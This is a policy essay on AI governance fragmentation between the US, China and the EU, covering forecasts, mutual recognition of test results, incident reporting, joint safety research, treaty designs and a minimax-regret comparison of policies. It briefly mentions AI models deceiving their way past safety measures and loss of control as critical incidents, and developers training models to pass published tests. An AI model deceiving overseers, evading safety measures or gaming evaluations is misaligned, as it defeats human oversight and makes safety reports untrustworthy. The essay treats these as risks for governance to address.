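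The two treaty questions show how changing one word can change a forecast. A government can sign a treaty and never ratify it, so the forecast for signing should be higher than the one for being party to a treaty. It was about twice as high, but the questions had only 19 and 22 forecasters, so part of the gap may come from who happened to answer. The forecast for being party to a treaty by 2030 had also gradually fallen from 20% in October 2024, according to Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*.

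Manifold's 25% was probably just the starting price. The automated system that wrote the question estimated 7%. The question's criteria also exclude mutual recognition of separate national standards, so a deal that let companies reuse test results in both countries would count as "no".

Few people have bet money on these questions either. The market in Struct's listing on an AI safety channel ended in May 2026 with seven traders and a total volume of $72.

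The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran a larger survey between April and June 2026, which received 362 responses (Brandt and Segal, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). More than 80% of respondents rated the coherence of AI governance in 2035 below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the median rating was 29. These ratings are not probabilities, so nobody can give them a Brier score. Of the respondents who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and about 3% in East Asia and the Pacific.

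In CFR's survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, more than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and 53% thought a US-China conflict would fragment it. The survey also asked about a binding treaty with verification by 2035, but respondents answered on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so two people could both choose "unlikely" when one meant 5% and the other 40%.

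All these figures predate the US-China texts of September 2026. There seems to be no public forecast of whether either country will accept safety reports or admit inspectors from the other, so a government that needs such a forecast will have to commission it.

### What these forecasts can't do

Good forecasting records come mostly from questions about the near future. AI Impacts reports that questions in the Good Judgment Project's tournament generally had horizons of a month to a year, and that the organisers chose ones with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. The joint protocol question runs for four years and the one about inspectors for five, so the government will have built its laboratory by the time they are resolved.

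*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests a partial remedy for slow feedback called reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives quick results, but if the whole group shares a mistake, a forecaster who makes the same mistake gets the best score.

There are also few comparable cases. One more success among the 25 periods would raise the invented base rate from 8% to 12% and the forecast from 14.8% to about 17%. A forecast of 14.8% therefore looks far more precise than it is, and "between 5% and 25%" would better convey the uncertainty in a briefing. The team still has to record a single number if it wants a score.

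Even a well-written question about whether the two governments will publish a protocol is an imperfect measure of a split. They could publish one that no laboratory ever uses, or American and Chinese testers could quietly rely on each other's results without one. The team could add a question about whether any authority has accepted a report based on the protocol, which would be closer to the definition of a split but harder to answer.

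People also react to forecasts, as they do to scenario probabilities. A minister who reads that a protocol has a 15% chance may cancel the joint testing that would have led to one. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions tied to decisions, such as the chance of a protocol if the government pays for joint tests and the chance if it doesn't. But a gap between the two answers wouldn't prove that the funding makes a protocol more likely, because governments are more likely to pay for joint tests when relations are already good.

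When forecasters predict the same event under two opposite conditions, only one of the forecasts can be scored. Metaculus once asked 11 forecasters about a US-China AI treaty, and they gave it a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% otherwise. The TikTok condition came true and no treaty followed. Metaculus annulled the question for the other condition, so the 5% forecast can't be scored.

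## Choosing governance options under uncertainty

A government that puts the chance of a US-China test protocol between 5% and 25% still has to decide what to do next year. Before comparing policies, it has to settle whether a split is worth resisting, because informed people disagree about that.

### Whether to resist a split

People usually object to divergent AI rules because they raise companies' costs. Fritz and Giardini, who run the Digital Policy Alert tracker, went through 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and coded 70 requirements. They found that governments with the same aim still set different requirements. For instance, China and the EU both prohibit discrimination to make AI fair, but China adds content moderation while the EU adds human oversight. A large company can pay a legal team for each market, but a small one may have to leave some markets, which leaves the large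 companies with less competition.

Fragmentation may also make AI less safe. After an AI accident, a company may have to notify AI, cybersecurity and data protection authorities separately in several countries, each with its own deadline. Fritz and Giardini point out that filing these notices takes resources away from fixing the problem. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily argued in January 2026 that rival blocs would reduce transparency and shared oversight while the harms kept crossing borders. Law student Aryan Sharma adds in *When AI Rules Diverge* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that storing data separately in each country can give attackers more places to break in.

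The argument that fragmentation is costly is stronger than the evidence for it. Fritz and Giardini counted differences between texts, but a company can sometimes satisfy two different texts with one set of tests. Their examples of companies withdrawing from markets date from 2024. They attribute Apple's decision to keep its AI out of Europe to antitrust rules, which common AI standards wouldn't have changed.

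CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues instead that 2025 ended hopes for one global system, and that the companies that learn to work with many systems will shape AI's future. It says AI will affect people mainly where banks, hospitals, drug laboratories and city governments use it, and that a single set of rules won't fit them all. The article deliberately leaves out chips and data centres, so it gives no reason to accept a split over limits on frontier training.

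Local rules may also have more legitimacy. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies and report that most of the world is working on "domestic solutions to shared challenges". A country that writes its own hiring rules can fit them to its own labour law, and its voters know whom to hold responsible if the rules fail.

Centralisation also risks everyone making the same mistake. Luke Kemp and his co-authors warned in the journal *Global Policy* that locking in an inadequate central institution could be worse than fragmentation. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper by the law professor Pierre Larouche for the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies similar reasoning to the technology itself, arguing that if one state or a handful of companies steer AI, their errors have large consequences, while a more varied field leaves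 room for unplanned ideas. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, though its call to spread power among more companies is unlikely to favour them.

Using different tests helps rival blocs catch dangerous models when they can use each other's results. Suppose, for illustration, that any one test misses a dangerous ability in 20% of the models that have it. If every country uses the same test, they all miss the same 20%. If two blocs use independent tests and exchange results, they miss only the 4% that both tests miss. If neither bloc can use the other's results, each still misses 20%, the same as with a single shared test.

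The benefits of experimentation therefore depend on countries using each other's evidence, which a split prevents. Different rules are tolerable and sometimes useful, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers some fragmentation of AI governance inevitable. Governments should instead try to prevent situations where regulators refuse foreign evidence or cannot use it, most of all for severe risks, where one country's mistake can harm the others.

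### Eight options

Each of the main proposals repairs some layers of the regimes and leaves others as they are.

| Option | Who must agree | Main cost | Layer it mends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Nobody, though it counts for more if both standards' owners approve it | Expert time, and an update whenever a text changes | Vocabulary, management systems |
| Common test methods | Testing institutes or standards bodies | Repeated trials on the same models | Test methods |
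| Mutual recognition | Regulators, usually under an agreement between governments | Years of checking each other's inspectors | Acceptance of certificates |
| Alliance of like-minded states | The members | Negotiation, and perhaps worse relations with outsiders | Several layers, but only among members |
| Narrow shared minimum | The large powers | Agreement on definitions and limits | Risk thresholds, test methods |
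| Incident reporting | Companies and their governments, then pairs of governments | Staff on call, and some embarrassment | Vocabulary; groundwork for verification |
| Joint research | Institutes, with permission from their governments | Money and security checks | Test methods, interstate verification |
| Treaty with inspections | At least the United States and China | Intrusive checks, exposed secrets, limits on development | Risk thresholds, interstate verification |

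### Letting evidence cross borders

A **crosswalk** is the cheapest first step. For a hypothetical foreign standard with 40 requirements, a crosswalk might show that a company's existing records fully meet 30, leaving only ten to work on. One objection is that no authority has to accept the result. Defenders can reply that a crosswalk still shows a willing authority which extra tests to request, and that two experts can write one while their governments aren't speaking.

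**Common test methods** need more work. Two institutes agree on the tasks, the model version, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the scoring. Each then runs the test separately. If the scores differ, they look for the cause, tighten the instructions and try again. Developers can train their models to pass a published test, but the institutes can prevent much of this by publishing the procedure and keeping the questions secret. Each side could also write its own questions to a shared specification, so that neither has to rely on questions the other may have leaked.

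**Mutual recognition** leaves both sets of rules in place. Each government lists the laboratories or inspectors it vouches for, and the other government's authorities accept their reports. Testing institutes have a particular reason to want this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that an institute may be able to run the deepest tests only on models from its own country, because those tests require security clearance and access to the model's internals. The institute would have to rely on its counterpart abroad to test foreign models that deeply.

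Such reliance can develop slowly, as it did in medicine. In 1998 the United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement covering inspections of medicine factories. Each side had three years to decide whether the other's inspections were as good as its own, but that period ended without a result. In 2012 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clear authority to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014 FDA staff watched European inspectorates audit one another. The FDA accepted the first eight national authorities in November 2017 and the last in July 2019, 21 years after the agreement was signed.

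The American and European governments were friendly and had decades of experience inspecting factories, yet they left vaccines out at first. AI testing methods are newer, and American and Chinese testers have much less reason to trust each other. But once the FDA had the legal power and had begun to observe European audits, it needed only about five years to accept all the European inspectorates. A government that wants recognition in the 2030s should therefore sort out its legal powers now.

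Recognition could let companies shop for the most lenient inspector. The medicines agreement partly addresses this risk, since each side assesses the other's authorities before relying on them and can still inspect a factory itself. Recognition can also run in one direction. Sharma suggests copying the EU's practice of declaring that another country protects personal data adequately, which doesn't require the other country to do the same for Europe. One-way recognition is quicker to arrange but may not last. The EU's top court struck down two such decisions on the United States, in 2015 and 2020.

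An **alliance** combines several of these measures among governments that already trust each other. CERRE recommends that the EU form one with Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and similar countries. They all want roughly the same things from AI policy and are trying to influence powerful companies based elsewhere. Together they would have more influence, and the EU could also use its competition law. CERRE doesn't expect the AI Act to be a major obstacle, especially after the Omnibus softened it.

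An alliance can deepen the divide between its members and other countries. If its members accept only each other's reports, a Chinese or Indian laboratory has little reason to adopt their methods. Members could reduce this problem by publishing conditions that a laboratory in any country can meet. Scholefield and colleagues describe a much stricter version, which Trager and others proposed in 2023. An international organisation would certify states that meet common standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The trade restrictions would give states some reason to comply, and past treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement. But if China stayed out, this design could cause the split that other options try to prevent.

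### What rivals could do together

Under a **narrow shared minimum**, rivals would need to agree only about the worst outcomes. The GCSP article describes a version based on work by the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank. It would cover models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations whose abilities also go well beyond those of earlier models. Developers would test these models before release for the four dangers that worry most governments, and would report serious incidents within about 72 hours. Governments could keep some of the tests secret and let scientists standardise the others.

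Agreement on a list of dangers may hide disagreement about what the words mean. "Mass manipulation" is the clearest case, because a Chinese official could count political criticism as manipulation and an American official could count Chinese state narratives. The Strategic Foresight Group proposes keeping the rules tightly scoped. Leaving manipulation out of the first agreement would probably also help. Governments have less room to disagree about whether a model helped someone make a pathogen.

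**Incident reporting** would start with a company telling its national regulator, which would then decide whether to warn foreign governments. The GCSP article offers a usable definition of a critical incident, which includes the theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, and significant loss of control.

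The planned US-China channel could carry the most serious warnings. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still left unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Governments will be tempted to hide incidents that embarrass them or involve their armed forces, but the reporting channel could still be useful for accidents the other side will notice anyway. Scholefield and colleagues think people may act only after they see concrete harm, so a record of incidents could also build support for stronger measures over time.

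Joint research has a good precedent in nuclear arms control. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped settle a dispute about how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests. The treaty took effect in 1990. In the early 1960s the United States had even shared basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too.

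Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined which AI work rivals could share today. They asked four questions about each area:

- Would the work advance dangerous AI abilities worldwide?
- Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Would it expose other sensitive information?
- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw?

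They applied these to four areas and sorted them into two groups, without ranking them further.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Proving how much compute a training run used | A hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance; inspectors learn about hardware and security | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Common definitions of an incident; safety frameworks | States steer the text to suit themselves | Less challenging |
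| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner misuses the computers or tampers with them | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Joint tests for help with cyberattacks | Testers reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model | More challenging |

Verification research is a good option because its methods mostly confirm claims that a state has already made. A method that proves how much compute a training run used doesn't improve the resulting model. Publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find faults would make it harder to plant a hidden flaw. Evaluations are riskier because a good tester has to get the best performance out of a model, and the same techniques can be used to improve it. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now include the phrase in their models' system prompts.

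The two groups are fairly coarse. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in sharing general testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, or in jointly testing whether models produce false or biased statements. They also say governments shouldn't avoid the harder areas altogether. A joint test for biological weapons might be worth more than a dozen harmless protocols, but their method couldn't show this because it compared only risks.

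The standard objection is that any cooperation helps the rival. This objection is strongest where one side has knowledge the other lacks. It is much weaker for protocols that record what both sides already know, and for measuring devices that both must trust before either can rely on an agreement.

### Two designs for a treaty

All of these measures leave states largely free to develop what they like. A treaty with inspections would limit that freedom, and two recent designs for such a treaty differ in what they would forbid.

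| | Conditional AI safety treaty | MIRI's staged agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | Allowed unless testers find an unacceptable risk | Banned above 10^24 operations |
| Smaller runs | Free below a threshold that the institutes would set | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 to 10^24; free below that |
| Who decides | A network of government testing institutes | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
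| Research on algorithms | No ban | Bans work that leads towards superintelligence |

Scholefield and colleagues propose the conditional treaty after reviewing earlier drafts, whose lowest thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Above the threshold, government institutes would examine a model during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they use. The treaty would ideally also cover military models, and both the United States and China would need to join.

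Critics consider any such treaty infeasible in the near future because the large powers are competing and ratification is slow. They would rather strengthen the existing institutes, standards bodies and summits. Scholefield and colleagues accept that opinions about the risk may have to change first, but reply that the risks are too severe, and cross borders too easily, to do without a treaty. They add that governments can meanwhile introduce security audits, customer checks and incident reports at home.

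The treaty also depends on tests that may not be good enough. The British institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. An American and a Chinese institute could examine the same model and disagree, and the proposed provisions include no rule for settling the disagreement.

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is much stricter. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that much. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine a fixed compute limit. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each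 year. At that rate, after three years a legal run of 10^24 operations could match one that once took 2.7 × 10^25.

Under MIRI's agreement, a member that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection. The Executive Council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Once the council approved a visit, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such visits a year. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the procedure, a visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. MIRI's agreement would have to rely mostly on permanent monitoring and national intelligence.

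The draft's authors concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign. Their reply is that governments can begin with cheaper steps. An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out six stages, as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation:

1. The two presidents promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals, and both countries start tracking chips.
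2. Officials open secure lines, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before large training runs.
3. The two countries test ways of checking chips and negotiate limits.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it under safeguards.

The planned incident channel resembles part of the second stage, but the two governments have not agreed to anything like the chip declarations in the first stage.

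Another objection is that registers of chips and researchers would be very useful to an authoritarian government. MIRI's team admits this danger but thinks the present course is worse, because superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. The team also concedes that the agreement would give up useful AI abilities, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A reader who puts the chance far lower could reasonably support the first two stages and reject the fourth.

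### Comparing policies by regret

Nobody has probabilities for these futures that all sides would accept. Policymakers can instead compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would. Under the "minimax regret" rule, they choose the policy whose greatest regret across these futures is smallest.

In this example, one of the large powers can put most of its diplomatic effort into one of three policies. The futures describe the end of 2031. In "rivalry with verification", the blocs keep rival standards but trust each other's inspections. This is the future that depended on one disputed score in the cross-impact example. All the payoffs are illustrative.

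| Policy | Cooperation | Rivalry with verification | Full split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out for one global regime | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Recognise allies' test results | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Open a narrow channel between rivals with shared tests | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Best payoff in each future | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Holding out is the best policy if cooperation arrives and worthless after a full split, because the government has neglected its allies in the meantime. Allied recognition never does brilliantly but survives a split. Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives the regrets:

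| Policy | Cooperation | Rivalry with verification | Full split | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out for one global regime | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Recognise allies' test results | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Open a narrow channel | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The narrow channel is the best option because its greatest regret, 2, is the lowest of the three. But if the rival learned from the shared tests how to get dangerous help out of a model, and relations then broke down, the leaked secrets could lower the channel's payoff in a full split from 2 to −1. Its regret there would rise to 5, making it the worst of the three. The channel is the best choice only while that payoff stays above 0.

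A government that favors the channel should therefore worry more about what information could leak through it than about making it more ambitious. This is a problem for shared tests, which are in the group that Bucknall and colleagues find more challenging. The two sides could start with tests of open models and of abilities that reveal no military secrets. A sensible rule would be to share only what each government could accept the other having if the talks ended the next day.

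One flaw of this method is that an official could change the result by adding or removing an option that nobody intends to choose. If the government removes "hold out" from the original list, for example, the best payoff under cooperation falls to 8, and the other two policies tie with a greatest regret of 2.

Minimax regret also leaves out probabilities, even rough ones. With the payoff at −1, the channel still has a higher expected payoff than allied recognition as long as the chance of a full split is below 2 in 7, or about 29%, so a forecast of "probably under a fifth" is enough to settle that comparison. The table also treats the options as mutually exclusive, but a government can often recognise its allies' tests and run a small channel with its rival at the same time.

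### Where each group could start

Standards bodies can work on anything that doesn't require political trust, such as a shared vocabulary for incidents, a common file format for test records, and crosswalks whose owners update them whenever a standard changes. They should leave risk thresholds to governments, since how much danger to accept isn't a technical question.

The most urgent task is for the United States and China to name the people who will answer the incident line and agree on what they must report. The two countries could then jointly test one open model and conduct open research on monitoring devices. Giving advance notice of very large training runs would be harder but would not require inspectors. The EU can act alone by publishing the conditions under which its AI Office would rely on a foreign institute's results. None of the three powers needs to choose between the two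 treaty designs yet, because both require the same research on verification.

Middle powers would gain most quickly from recognising each other's test results, since few of them can afford a full set of laboratories. They should write the conditions for recognition so that a laboratory from any bloc can qualify, and avoid promising one supplier's government that they will exclude another's. A country that both Washington and Beijing trust could also offer to host shared tests.

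**Companies** can't make regulators accept their evidence, but they decide what evidence to produce. A developer that keeps complete test records, including the model version, settings and failed attempts, can answer a new regulator's questions without repeating the tests. It can also apply the shortest reporting deadline in every market and keep content tests separate from safety tests, so that a political dispute over one doesn't disrupt the other. Smaller companies will rarely manage all this alone, and many would do better to share an accredited laboratory than to follow CFR's advice to master every market's rules themselves.
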